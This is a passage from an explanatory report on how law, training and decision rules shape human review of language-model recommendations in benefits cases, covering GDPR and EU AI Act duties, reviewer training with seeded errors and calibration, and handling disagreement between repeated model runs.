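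A caseworker who opens the payslip and applies the income rule resembles that recruiter. One who reads only the model's three paragraphs is harder to classify, because she has considered something, but only the model's own account. The ICO's test doesn't depend on whether the model would repeat its answer. The test applies to each person separately, so an office can't make up for careless refusals by reviewing payments carefully.

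The law also gives offices an incentive to overstate how much their reviewers do. If the caseworker's involvement is meaningful, the rules on automated decisions don't apply, and the office doesn't owe the claimant their safeguards. If it isn't, she can ask for a person to review the refusal afterwards. The ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* calls this later review "human intervention", to distinguish it from involvement in the original decision. A claimant is therefore worst off when the office wrongly believes that its review is meaningful, because nobody has properly considered her claim and nobody tells her that she can ask for this. (She may still have an ordinary right of appeal under benefits law.)

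The later review must be able to change the decision. An official who merely reran the model would add no human judgement.

Some details remain unsettled. The ICO consulted on draft guidance between 31 March and 29 May 2026. According to Leiu (2026), in *Automated decision-making*, the draft's conditions for meaningful involvement cover when the reviewer is involved, her power to change the decision, her training and the data available to her. On 13 November the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still listed the guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming. According to Rijo (2026), in *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence*, the ICO also plans a statutory code of practice and was collecting evidence about AI agents for it until 20 November.

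### What the EU AI Act adds

Data protection law mainly governs how an organisation reaches a decision about a person. The EU's AI Act also regulates the systems that help produce such decisions. Its strictest duties cover "high-risk" uses. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists certain tools that control access to essential public services as high-risk, which would probably include a tool that recommends whether to pay a benefit.

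The Act divides the duties between the provider, which develops the system or puts it into service under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it. One organisation can be both. As Yorke points out, a public body that builds a tool on a bought-in model may be the provider, so a benefits office that thinks of itself as a customer could have both sets of duties.

According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the reviewer must be able to understand the system's limits, notice unexpected performance and interpret the output correctly. The reviewer must also be able to disregard or reverse any output and stop the system.

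Article 14 also requires providers to help reviewers "remain aware" of automation bias, the only cognitive bias the Act names. This is a modest requirement, because a provider could put a warning on the screen without anyone measuring how many errors the caseworker catches, which is the evidence Green wanted.

Article 14 can reasonably be read to cover run-to-run variation, because a caseworker who doesn't know that identical files can produce opposite recommendations hardly understands the system's limits. But the article doesn't mention repeated runs, and a provider might satisfy it by telling her how often answers changed in testing, without showing her several answers on each claim.

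The Act is more specific about remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd to a database. Before a deployer acts on a match, at least two competent, trained and authorised people must verify it separately, with exceptions for police and border authorities. The rule does not cover benefits decisions, and it requires two people to check one answer, which is different from having one person compare two runs.

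According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the support they need. They must also monitor the system and suspend its use if they have reason to think it presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. When a high-risk system helps make a decision about someone, deployers must tell that person. Within these limits, they can organise the review as they like.

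### What "consistent" means

The duties most relevant to run-to-run variation fall on the provider. Article 9 requires providers to test that a high-risk system performs consistently for its intended purpose, using metrics and probabilistic thresholds they have set in advance. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15* requires systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and to "perform consistently in those respects" throughout their lives. Providers must declare the level of accuracy in the instructions for use.

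Consistent performance could mean stable accuracy over time or the same answer every time a case is run. Tool B in the Nevada example was right nine times in ten on every appeal. Its accuracy could stay at 90 percent year after year, which would be consistent in the first sense, even though a claimant could get either answer on any given day. The wording of Article 15 seems to favour the first sense, because it refers to consistent levels of accuracy and robustness, not to identical answers.

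But Article 15 also requires systems to be as resilient as possible to "errors, faults or inconsistencies", including those within the system. A claimant's lawyer could argue that opposite recommendations on the same file are such inconsistencies. The preamble to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, gives this argument some support by listing "unpredictable model behaviour" among the risks that the high-risk requirements address. Courts haven't had to choose between the two readings, because these duties don't apply yet.

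### Later dates and a weaker training duty

Regulation 2026/1744 postponed most of the high-risk duties, including those in Articles 9, 14, 15 and 26, which had been due to apply from 2 August 2026. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for standalone uses such as benefits decisions, and from 2 August 2028 for AI that is part of a regulated product, such as a medical device. The regulation's preamble gives delays in writing technical standards and setting up national authorities as the reason.

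Some offices will have even longer to comply. A system already in use when the duties begin has to comply only if its design later changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. An office that introduced its tool in November 2027 could therefore have almost three more years. It's unclear whether replacing the underlying model would count as a significant change. Many offices will probably face that question before 2030, because providers often retire models within a couple of years.

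Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the amendments "more cosmetic than real". She argues that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the EU has postponed those demands without changing them.

The regulation also weakened Article 4, which covers AI literacy and applies to all AI systems, not just high-risk ones. Providers and deployers previously had to ensure that their staff were sufficiently AI-literate. Since 27 July 2026 they have had to "take measures to support the development" of literacy, but they don't have to guarantee any particular level for any individual, as the article now states. The stated reason is that the old duty burdened companies, particularly smaller ones. Article 26 will still require reviewers of high-risk systems to have the necessary training, but only from December 2027. Until then, Article 22 of the GDPR is probably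 the more useful protection for a claimant in the EU.

### Canada, the United States and banks

Rules elsewhere are similar. Canada's federal Directive on Automated Decision-Making sorts systems into four impact levels and requires a person to make the final decision at the top two. In the United States, a White House memorandum of April 2025 required federal agencies to test high-impact AI before using it, monitor it afterwards, train the people who operate it and provide human oversight. The memorandum doesn't bind state agencies such as Nevada's. Neither document requires a particular rate of agreement between runs.

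Some sectors have their own supervision. Under Article 26 of the AI Act, for example, a bank meets its general duty to monitor a high-risk system by following the internal governance rules in financial services law. Those rules and the bank's supervisor determine whether anyone checks if a loan tool's answers vary from run to run.

### What 37 documents ask organisations to test

Yorke's study, which also included the experiment with parliamentary questions, examined 19 UK and 18 EU documents on AI in public services, ranging from the AI Act to non-binding guides. Yorke treated all of them as current in late October 2026 except the European Commission's 2023 staff guidelines, which were used because a newer version was unavailable. Both the UK and EU documents call for organisations to test AI before using it, monitor it, retest it after changes and have people review its output when the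 stakes are high.

UK guidance is more explicit about repeated runs. A guide for public auditors from the UK's National Audit Office and five other national audit bodies recommends running the same prompt several times. The UK government's testing framework recommends checking whether similar prompts produce inconsistent or unexplained answers. It also recommends testing the rules for handing cases to a person and testing whether non-technical users can spot a model's mistakes.

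None of this guidance is binding law, and neither recommendation gives a common measure of agreement or explains how to handle each disagreement. The cited provisions of the AI Act don't name a measure for repeated runs either. The testing framework's example of a pass mark is that reviewers should judge more than 80 percent of sampled outputs acceptable. Tools A and B from the Nevada example would both pass, even though only Tool A's answers are stable.

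Yorke also found that the UK documents seldom specify what happens when a tool fails a check. The AI Act provides for fines, but each member state decides how far they apply to its own public authorities. For many high-risk uses, the provider assesses its own compliance.

The study covers what the documents require, not what public bodies do. It leaves out guidance from individual EU countries, which may be more specific. Yorke used AI assistance and checked every entry against the source, but she was the only human coder, so another researcher might have classified some passages differently. She also warns that broader duties could include a stability test even where the documents don't explicitly mention one.

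### One caseworker, one answer

The table shows how the European and UK rules apply to the caseworker, who reads one refusal and approves it, assuming that the AI Act's high-risk duties have taken effect.

| Requirement | Does her approval meet it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A competent, trained and authorised reviewer (AI Act, Article 26) | It can | This depends on her and her employer, not on the number of runs. |
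| Power to disregard or reverse the output (Article 14) | It can | She needs a real chance to refuse, not just a button. |
| Ability to understand the system's limits and interpret its output (Article 14) | Unclear | One answer can't show her that the model varies, but the office could give her its test results. |
| Testing, consistent performance and declared accuracy (Articles 9 and 15) | No | The provider must establish these separately, starting before she sees any claims. |
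| Monitoring (Article 26) | No | Someone has to look at how the system performs across many claims. |
| Human involvement (GDPR, Article 22, and UK GDPR, Article 22A) | Unclear | It probably counts if she checks the file, and probably doesn't if she signs at a glance. |

An office with an excellent reviewer can therefore still break the law on testing if it hasn't run the required tests. Good test results also don't satisfy the law on automated decisions if the reviewer only signs what the system produces.

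### Should the law prescribe a stability test?

Defenders of general duties argue that an organisation knows its own task better than a lawmaker does. A half-point difference between two scores for a research paper may not matter, but a change from payment to refusal does, so a single legal threshold would be too strict for some uses and too lax for others. Yorke draws on work about "management-based regulation", in which the law requires organisations to develop their own controls but lets them choose the details. On that view, giving organisations this discretion isn't a failure in itself.

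A provider could also meet a fixed agreement threshold without making the tool more accurate. It could store the first answer to every request, or use deterministic inference, and report perfect agreement. A law that rewarded agreement alone would favour models that repeat the same errors.

The argument for a prescribed test is that general duties leave too much to the organisation that wants to sell or use the tool. A provider can choose its own metrics, declare 90 percent accuracy and never mention that some answers change from run to run. The buyer may not know to ask about this, and the claimant has no way to find out. A common test would also let a benefits office compare two products, which it can't do if one company reports agreement between pairs of runs and another reports the share of tasks with identical results.

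Yorke proposes an option between the two, in which guidance for important uses could ask organisations to report how much answers vary across repeated runs with nothing changed and across reasonable configurations. Organisations would also report errors that the configurations share, any cases they left out of the evaluation, and the rule that sends outputs to a person. A short record would name the tested version and list anything the organisation hadn't tested. Yorke hasn't tested this proposal, so nobody knows whether such records would change what public bodies buy or how they use it.

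A duty to report seems better supported than a universal pass mark. Under general duties, the main weakness is that variation can stay hidden, and reporting would address this without treating stability as proof of quality. For a benefits tool, the report might give the share of sampled claims on which ten runs disagreed and the share on which all ten agreed but were wrong. The second figure takes more work because people have to decide those claims independently, but without it a consistently wrong tool could look safe.

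The EU could introduce such a report without amending the Act. Article 15 already requires the Commission to encourage the development of ways to measure accuracy and robustness, and the Commission must also issue guidelines on applying Articles 8 to 15 and Article 26. The Commission has until December 2027 to recommend a common method if it wants providers to use one when the duties take effect.

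## What training would make reviewers effective?

The EU's AI Act will require trained reviewers for high-risk systems, but it lets the organisations using those systems decide most of what the training covers. A benefits office might give its reviewers only an hour's talk on how language models work and why they make mistakes. The evidence favours practice on realistic cases with known answers, although nobody seems to have tested training specifically on run-to-run variation.

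### From awareness to skill

A caseworker needs to be able to find the mistake in the refusal she is reviewing, not just know that models make mistakes. This takes several skills, and an office can test each of them.

| Skill | What the caseworker does | How the office can test it |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting where answers will differ | Reads a file and names the fact or rule that could split the runs | Compare her prediction with ten actual runs |
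| Comparing reruns | Finds the difference that changes the decision and ignores the wording | Give her sets of runs in which a trainer has already found it |
| Checking a claim against its source | Opens the payslip and the income rule instead of rereading the model's reasons | Change a figure in the reasons and see if she notices |
| Judging first | Records her own decision before she sees the model's | Compare her first decisions with her final ones |
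| Reasoning with probabilities | Says how sure she is, and doesn't treat seven runs in ten as a 70 percent chance of being right | Compare her confidence with her results over many files |
| Stopping and escalating | Refers a claim when the rule is unclear or a document is missing | Include some files that nobody could decide as they stand |

Asking people how well they understand AI is a poor substitute for these tests. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026), pupils rated their own knowledge and use of AI, then worked with a language model on science problems. Their ratings did not reliably predict how carefully they used the model or how well they did.

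### What courses have achieved

The physicians in the earlier ChatGPT trial had completed a 20-hour course that covered writing prompts and critically evaluating the output, but planted errors still lowered their scores. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, the group with error-free recommendations scored 84.9 percent on diagnostic reasoning, and the group with errors in three of the six cases scored 73.3 percent. The adjusted gap was 14 points. If the errors lowered scores only in the three cases that contained them, the physicians lost an average of about 28 points on each of those cases.

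The course may still have helped. Both groups had taken it, and physicians without it might have done worse. But it left room for improvement, as did the training of the physicians in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, whose scores rose when the screen showed a rating for each recommendation.

Clerc and colleagues got better results from a much shorter course, perhaps because it was mostly practice. In a two-hour workshop at a French school, pupils aged 13 to 15 predicted whether a prompt would get a good answer, tried it, judged the answer and revised the prompt. Two days later they worked on six unrelated science problems, each with a suggested prompt. The pupils didn't know that half of these prompts left out important information.

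Pupils who attended the workshop accepted 51.5 percent of the inadequate prompts, while those who hadn't attended accepted 66.7 percent. When they accepted an inadequate prompt, workshop pupils asked a follow-up question 59.2 percent of the time, compared with 27.9 percent for the others. Both groups accepted adequate prompts at about the same rate, so the workshop pupils had become more selective rather than just more suspicious.

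The comparison has weaknesses. Clerc and colleagues assigned whole classes instead of individual pupils, and 27 pupils who took the workshop missed the test. Nobody checked whether the effect lasted longer than two days. Teenagers working on a science problem are also in a very different situation from a caseworker with sixty claims to review.

Specific warnings may work better than general ones. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) cites an experiment by Chiang and colleagues in which a brief session taught people that a model's performance can differ between kinds of data. Participants then relied on the model less when the data were unfamiliar. The caseworker's equivalent would be learning that this model often misreads the accounts of self-employed claimants.

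Making people decide before they see the advice, wait for it, or ask for it also reduces over-reliance. But *Does More Advice Help?* (2024) warns that such measures can lead people to reject more good advice, and that AI literacy training has helped only people with certain characteristics. An office therefore has to measure both the errors its reviewers catch and the correct answers they reject.

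### Learning from results

People can't learn when to trust a model if they never find out when it was wrong, and most experiments on people working with AI don't tell them. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) reexamines the 74 studies in Vaccaro and colleagues' first meta-analysis. The typical study had one session, about 30 cases and no practice. Only ten studies gave participants feedback on the right answers.

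The benefit of feedback seemed to depend on explanations. When people saw the AI's explanations but never learned the right answers, the human-AI pair scored 0.31 standard deviations below the better of the two alone. When people also got this feedback, the pair scored 0.30 above, though the uncertainty range for that figure includes zero. Perhaps feedback lets people learn which explanations to distrust. But no study in the set varied feedback experimentally, so the studies that provided it may have differed in other ways.

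Caseworkers get lopsided feedback from appeals, because few people appeal against a payment they shouldn't have received. A caseworker who learns only from appeals may learn to pay doubtful claims without getting any better at deciding them.

### Reasoning with probabilities

A caseworker is well calibrated if she is right about 80 percent of the time on claims she is 80 percent sure about. Calibration matters because her confidence determines which claims she checks again and which she passes to someone else.

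The best-known evidence that training helps comes from forecasting tournaments that US intelligence agencies sponsored between 2011 and 2015. In *Developing expert political judgment*, Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016) randomly assigned volunteers to take or skip a lesson of less than an hour, then asked them questions such as whether Russia would test a missile by a certain date. The lesson covered how often similar events had happened before, how much to change a forecast in light of new evidence, and why averaging independent estimates helps. It improved accuracy by 6 to 11 percent in each of the four years.

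That percentage refers to the Brier score, which adds up the squared gaps between forecasts and outcomes, so lower is better. Someone who gives a 70 percent chance to an event that then happens scores 0.18 (0.3² + 0.3²). A 10 percent improvement brings the score to 0.162, the same as a forecast of 71.5 percent. This gain is small, but it takes less than an hour's work.

Mellers (2014) and her co-authors found that in the tournament's first two years, training and working in teams each improved both calibration and the ability to separate likely events from unlikely ones. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026) later compared 214 trained newcomers to the tournament with 199 untrained ones. The trained group wrote longer justifications but was not significantly more accurate. A sample of that size could easily miss a small effect, so this result weakens the earlier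 finding about training but doesn't overturn it.

Chang and colleagues also reviewed older work on reducing bias and concluded that telling people about their biases is the cheapest but least effective method. Teaching them a procedure, such as looking up how often similar cases had the opposite outcome, works better.

An AI system may be able to teach calibration too. In *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026), 300 novices judged how likely it was that images of white blood cells showed signs of cancer. They practised with an AI that was 94 percent accurate, then worked without it. During practice, one group saw the AI's cautious probabilities, another saw more extreme probabilities that matched its true accuracy, and a third saw only its verdicts.

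Only the cautious display improved calibration. Calibration error in that group fell by about a third, mainly because people gave fewer answers close to 0 or 100 percent. But accuracy rose by about three or four points in every group, with no clear difference between them. The novices seem to have learned general caution more than how to recognize difficult cells. A caseworker who learned only caution might check more claims without getting better at choosing which ones to check.

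The evidence is mixed on whether just telling people the right answer after each case improves calibration. Showing them how their confidence compares with their accuracy is more promising, for instance "You were right on 70 percent of the claims you marked 90 percent sure." However, estimating that relationship for one person often takes 100 or more judgements.

### False guns at the airport

As a model improves, its reviewers see fewer errors, and people miss a larger share of the things they search for when those things are rare. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect, and studies have found it in radiologists and airport screeners. Researchers have tried filming people as they search, making them wait before they answer, and showing them which parts of the image they haven't looked at, but none of these removed the effect.

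Airports use threat image projection, which inserts pictures of guns, knives and bombs into the X-ray images of real bags. When a screener spots one of these fake threats, she learns immediately that it was fake. At many airports, EU rules require a screener who misses too many fake threats to retrain and pass a test before she returns to work.

*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) tested the idea on students searching for a rare T or O among similar letters. In one experiment, inserting extra targets raised detection of the more frequently inserted letter from 70.5 to 78.9 percent without increasing false alarms. Most of the benefit seems to have come from making the target feel more common, since detection improved even when people got no feedback on the extra targets.

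When all the inserted targets were Ts, however, people got no better at finding Os. Eye tracking suggested why: people looked first at shapes that resembled the letter they had met most often. An office that seeded only arithmetic mistakes might therefore train its caseworkers to check the sums and overlook a missing document. (Reading a claim is also very different from looking for a letter, so the size of the effect may not carry over at all.)

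Fake errors must also be realistic. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, asked 51 screeners to rate 600 of the images used at their airport. Screeners there had caught 88 percent of the false threats, but 34 percent of the images looked wrong in some way, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse, where no terrorist would hide it. The 88 percent may therefore partly reflect skill at spotting fakes. In a benefits office, the most realistic seeded errors would be ones the model had actually made.

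### When a reviewer stops doing the work

Airport screeners need repeated training to keep their detection rates high, according to *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage*. Reviewers of AI output may lose skill less visibly, because the software does the work that used to keep them in practice.

The best-known evidence is a 2025 Polish study in The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology, which eWeek covered in *Doctors Got Worse at Cancer Screening After Using AI Helpers*. Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies that experienced doctors performed without AI, before and after their clinics introduced it for other patients. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4 percent of examinations before and 22.4 percent after.

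The researchers didn't assign clinics or patients at random, so a heavier workload or a different mix of patients could explain some of the drop. The study also measured doctors working alone rather than checking an AI. Later writers have taken the risk of losing skill seriously but haven't established how large it is. Emanuel and his co-authors predicted in JAMA that doctors would eventually make AI's decisions worse. According to Medical Economics, they gave two reasons, loss of skill and experts' tendency to distrust algorithms.

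Loss of skill would matter in the benefits office because checking a decision requires some idea of what the right one looks like. A caseworker who regularly decides claims knows that a self-employed claimant's file should contain business accounts, so she notices when the model's reasons don't mention any. Someone who has spent two years reading only the model's reasons may find them coherent and check every figure in them without noticing that the accounts are missing. New staff would be worse off, since they would never have built up the skill.

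### A programme for the caseworkers

An office could combine these findings into a year-round training programme. This programme is a proposal, and the evidence for its parts varies.

| Part | What happens | How well supported |
|---|---|---|
| Rerun exercises | Once a month, caseworkers compare several runs on closed files | Untested, though practice in judging answers helped the French pupils |
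| Seeded errors | Known errors appear among the ordinary claims | Good evidence in letter searches and long use at airports, but untested on written reasons |
| Individual feedback | Each caseworker learns which errors she caught and which right answers she spoiled | Linked to better results across studies, but not shown to cause them |
| Claims without the model | Each caseworker decides perhaps one claim in ten from the file alone | A sensible precaution, but nobody knows how many are enough |
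| Retesting | The office repeats the test after every model update | Untested |

In a rerun exercise, the trainer picks a closed file whose correct outcome is known. The caseworker decides the case herself, writes down how sure she is, and predicts what the model's runs will disagree about. She then sees five runs, finds the fact or rule they disagree on, and looks it up. She learns the correct outcome only after that. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* describes a similar exercise for 185 medical students, who ranked possible diagnoses before and after they could consult a chatbot. Their accuracy rose with the chatbot's help, but this doesn't show that the exercise made them better at judging its advice.

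Some exercises must use stable errors, which the model repeats from run to run, or caseworkers will learn to assume that an answer is correct whenever the runs agree. To find these errors, the office can run the model ten times on closed files that experienced staff have decided independently, and keep the files that all ten runs get wrong. The random checks of unanimous claims will supply more. Staff should know that the office plants errors, but not which files contain them. The software must withdraw a planted file before it can produce a letter or a payment.

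Feedback needs to cover both the errors reviewers miss and the right answers they change. Suppose Ana catches 16 of 20 seeded errors but changes 12 of 100 right answers, while Beth catches 10 errors and changes one right answer. If the model is wrong on 5 percent of claims, then by the earlier review formula Ana's review raises the error rate to 12.4 percent and Beth's lowers it to about 3.5 percent. A manager who counts only errors caught will still prefer Ana. Ana should practise recognising when the model is right, and Beth should practise finding errors.

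These scores are too imprecise for ranking staff. A caseworker who catches 12 of 20 seeded errors scores 60 percent, but her true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 36 to 81 percent. Monthly results can guide training for the whole office, but collecting enough results on each person takes about a year.

Reviewers need retesting when the model changes because the new model may make different mistakes. Caseworkers who have learned to check for the old model's errors about self-employed claimants could keep looking for those and miss the new model's errors about childcare costs. The trainer should also replace the seeded errors after each update, because reviewers who practise only on old types of error may miss new ones, just as a screener trained only on Ts misses Os.

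The office can also test whether the programme works by having half the caseworkers, chosen at random, start three months before the others and comparing the two groups' results on the same set of seeded files. A second test six months later would show whether any gain has faded, which most of the studies described here didn't check.

### Training soldiers to use AI advice

Military guidance takes a similar approach, with stricter qualifications. In a report on AI systems that support commanders' decisions, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, recommends thorough training for operators and exams for those involved in lethal operations. Units that use the systems should renew their certification regularly. Each unit would also have a "responsible AI officer" to share new information and record the system's flaws and users' mistakes. CSET doesn't present these recommendations as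 the results of a trial.

A benefits office could copy much of this. One named person could collect the errors that caseworkers find, plant them in test files, and require each caseworker to pass the test on the current model before reviewing alone.

Soldiers also need to practise interpreting probabilities before they are under stress. The War on the Rocks article *59 Percent Likely Hostile* describes a hypothetical soldier whose drone reports that an approaching group is 59 percent likely to be hostile. One soldier may treat that as a coin toss and another as near certainty. The article proposes basic classes in statistics and psychology, along with a specialist in each unit who can explain the software.

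Stadelmann and colleagues give an example that would suit such a class. An inspection system is right on 95 percent of images, but checking one large item can take 30 images. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one mistake per item is 78.5 percent (1 − 0.95³⁰). An operator who knows only the 95 percent figure would badly underestimate how many items will have a mistake.

If an office rewards caseworkers for catching errors, they will probably change more decisions, including some that were right. The Pentagon had a similar problem in Vietnam, where it measured progress by counting enemy dead and units exaggerated the numbers to please their superiors (Gallitelli, 2025, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process*).

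### What training cannot supply

Even a well-trained caseworker needs enough time to check each claim. If a proper check takes half an hour, she can do 14 in a seven-hour day. A target of 40 claims a day leaves her about ten minutes for each, and training can't make up for the missing time. The office would have to lower the target, hire more people or send her fewer claims, for example by using a routing rule.

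Workload and incentives probably affect how much reviewers apply their training in daily work. In the trial of AI-trained physicians (listed on MedPath), the investigators expected time pressure, financial incentives and fatigue to make doctors rely too much on AI, but they didn't test this. CSET similarly warns military organisations against making hasty or under-resourced decisions because an AI system seems easy to use.

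Caseworkers also need authority. A caseworker who has practised escalating doubtful claims will stop doing so if her manager sends them back unanswered or marks them against her. Somebody has to be available to take those claims, and the time she spends waiting for an answer must not count against her target.

Finally, the reviewer needs to see the evidence. If her software shows the model's summary but not the claimant's documents, she can't check the income figure against the payslip, even if she did this well in training.

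## How should a decision maker act when the answers differ?

Suppose the caseworker has the training, time and authority her job requires, and she sees that seven of ten runs recommend refusing the claim and three recommend paying it. Each run is a sample of the answers the model could give, so the split is better evidence of how the model behaves than any single answer. She still has to work out whether the difference affects what she should do. If it does, she needs to know what would resolve the disagreement and who should decide.

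Often the decision is the same whichever answer is right. If seven runs put a claimant's monthly income at $2,150 and three put it at $1,820, she passes the income test either way if the income limit is $2,500. If the runs split between two infections but the same antibiotic treats both, the doctor can prescribe it.

### When opposite splits call for the same act

Even a split between payment and refusal may not matter if one mistake is much worse than the other. Suppose that wrongly refusing a valid claim does 9 units of harm, because someone goes without food or rent, and that paying an invalid claim does 1 unit. Let p be the probability that the claim is valid. Refusing then has an expected cost of 9p, and paying has an expected cost of 1 − p. Paying is better when

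9p > 1 − p, or p > 0.1

In general, the threshold is the cost of a wrong payment divided by the sum of the two costs.

| Probability that the claim is valid | Expected cost of refusing | Expected cost of paying | Better choice |
|---:|---:|---:|---|
| 5% | 0.45 | 0.95 | Refuse |
| 10% | 0.90 | 0.90 | Either |
| 30% | 2.70 | 0.70 | Pay |
| 70% | 6.30 | 0.30 | Pay |

If the share of runs favouring an answer were the probability that it is correct, the caseworker should pay whether the runs split seven to three for refusal or seven to three for payment. Following the majority minimises the expected loss only when wrongly paying and wrongly refusing are equally bad, because only then is the threshold for paying 50 percent.

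Officials don't need to know exactly how much worse a wrong refusal is than a wrong payment. If a claim has a 30 percent chance of being valid, paying is better whenever a wrong refusal is more than 2.3 times as bad as a wrong payment (0.7/0.3), so officials who disagree about whether the ratio is 5 or 20 can still agree to pay. But choosing the ratio is a value judgement, and lawmakers or senior officials should make it, not the model or the caseworker.

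The law may also rule out the cheapest option. A caseworker usually can't pay a claim just because it has an 11 percent chance of being valid. The office can still use the threshold to make interim decisions while the facts are unsettled, such as whether to make a provisional payment or delay a refusal.

She can also check the file. Suppose a check costs 0.5 units and always settles the matter. At 30 percent, checking is better than paying straight away, which costs 0.7. At 70 percent, paying straight away is better because it costs only 0.3. With these numbers, she should check whenever the probability is between about 6 and 50 percent, so the two opposite splits now call for different acts.

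Daheim and Gurevych (2026) apply the same principle to tutoring and peer review in *Uncertainty-Aware Generation and Decision-Making Under Ambiguity*. Their method scores each possible reply to a student under every plausible teaching strategy, then picks the reply with the best average. They also tried judging each reply only by its worst plausible case, and found that this more cautious rule can make results worse by favouring generic replies. In the benefits office, a worst-case rule would pay every claim that might conceivably be valid, because paying costs at most 1, while refusing could cost 9.

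### Three runs in ten is not a 30 percent chance

All this assumes the caseworker knows how likely the claim is to be valid. The split only estimates how often the model recommends payment, and a model can be wrong on nearly every run.

The same level of agreement can come with different error rates for different models and prompts. On the science questions that Ding analysed, answers with strong agreement were wrong about half the time for GPT-4.1, but 28 percent of the time for the smaller GPT-4.1 mini when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning. Agreement can be a good guide on easier material. *Latent Self-Consistency for Reliable Majority-Set Selection in Short- and Long-Answer Reasoning* (2025) found that it tracked accuracy fairly well on mathematics and trivia questions with short answers.

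An office can find out what a split means for its own claims by calibrating it against past cases. It runs the model ten times on closed claims that experienced staff have decided independently, and counts how many with each split were valid. The results might look like this:

| Runs recommending payment | Past claims | Valid claims | Share valid |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 600 | 30 | 5% |
| 1 to 3 | 100 | 22 | 22% |
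| 4 to 6 | 60 | 33 | 55% |
| 7 to 9 | 90 | 72 | 80% |
| 10 | 150 | 138 | 92% |

The caseworker's claim belongs in the second row, so its probability of being valid is about 22 percent, not 30. That row has only 100 past claims, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 15 to 31 percent. The whole range is above the 10 percent threshold, so even without a more precise estimate, she knows it would be a mistake to refuse the claim based on the model's output alone.

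The first row matters just as much. If 12 percent of the claims that all ten runs recommended refusing had been valid, instead of 5 percent, payment would be the better choice under the threshold even for those claims. The model would then be too inaccurate to justify any refusal by itself.

Daheim and Gurevych also use conformal prediction, which uses past cases to build a list of plausible answers for each new case. The office chooses how often the list must include the right answer, then uses the past cases to find how much support from the model an answer needs to be listed. In the table above, listing every answer that appeared in at least one run would have included the right one on 958 of the 1,000 claims, which is enough for a 95 percent target. On the other 42 claims, no run gave the right answer, so a 97 percent target would require the office to list both payment and refusal on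 every claim.

The guarantee applies to the average over many claims, not to this claimant, and only if new claims resemble the old ones. Daheim and Gurevych point out that it can also fail when experts disagree about the right answer. The office has to recalibrate whichever method it uses after any change to the prompt or model.

### What a majority vote does

A simpler approach is to run the model several times and take the most common answer. Researchers call this self-consistency. If the model recommends refusal on 70 percent of runs, the chance that at least three of five runs recommend it is

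10(0.7³)(0.3²) + 5(0.7⁴)(0.3) + 0.7⁵ = 0.84

With 11 runs, the chance that refusal wins the vote rises to 92 percent. Voting therefore makes the result more repeatable, but it does not affect whether the claimant qualifies. If she does, a single run has a 30 percent chance of recommending payment, and a majority vote across five runs lowers that chance to 16 percent.

Voting became popular because it often helps. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) cites an early result in which voting across 40 runs per question raised a Google model's score on school mathematics from 56.5 to 74.4 percent. The guide also explains how the right answer can win with only 30 percent of the runs if the wrong answers are scattered. They can be scattered when the answer is a number or one of many possible diagnoses, but not when the only options are to pay or refuse, because every wrong run then gives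 the same answer.

More runs don't improve accuracy on every question, although the guide describes accuracy as rising steadily with the number of runs. *Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling* (2026) shows that when a wrong answer is the most common one, the chance that the vote gives the right answer shrinks exponentially as runs are added. A decision maker can measure how often this happens only on cases with known answers.

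*When Self-Consistency Backfires* (Bahuguna, 2026) tested two small, fairly old models on 198 graduate-level science questions. It found that, compared with a single run, a vote among 64 runs made the right answer less likely on 56.6 percent of the questions for one model and 65.7 percent for the other. Average accuracy still rose slightly, from 34.2 to 36.9 percent for the first model and from 27.3 to 31.3 percent for the second, because the gains were larger than the losses. For example, if the chance of a right answer falls from 15 percent to zero on two questions and rises from 60 percent to 100 on a third, the average goes up although most of the questions got worse.

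Bahuguna tried to predict the questions on which voting would backfire, using agreement among the first few runs and, separately, the model's token probabilities. Neither did meaningfully better than voting on every question. The model's confidence also didn't help in choosing between its conflicting answers. When one model went against its usual answer, it typically gave the option it had chosen odds of more than 100 million to one over the next best. If three runs recommend paying a claim and seven recommend refusing it, the three may look just as certain as the seven.

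### What would settle the disagreement

An eleventh run would hardly help the caseworker. The share of runs recommending payment would move from 30 percent to either 27 or 36, and she still wouldn't know which income figure the rule uses.

A second model is more informative, but two models can agree just because both favor the option listed first. *Generative Misinterpretation* (Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein, 2026) turned a dispute about which of two divorce filings counted into a multiple-choice question. GPT-3.5 Turbo chose option A with 91 percent probability, and still did so after the researchers swapped the two options. Claude 3 Sonnet chose A with 96 percent probability in one order and 94 percent in the other. These models are old, but checking for this problem takes little effort. If the office's form always lists "refuse" before "pay", the office should try the reverse order before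 it treats agreement between models as evidence.

When the runs disagree about a fact or about what a clear rule says, the best next step is usually to check the source. For example, if seven runs use a claimant's gross pay, three use her pay after tax, and the rule specifies gross pay, the caseworker can disregard the three. The caseworker could disregard the after-tax answers just as safely if seven runs had given them.

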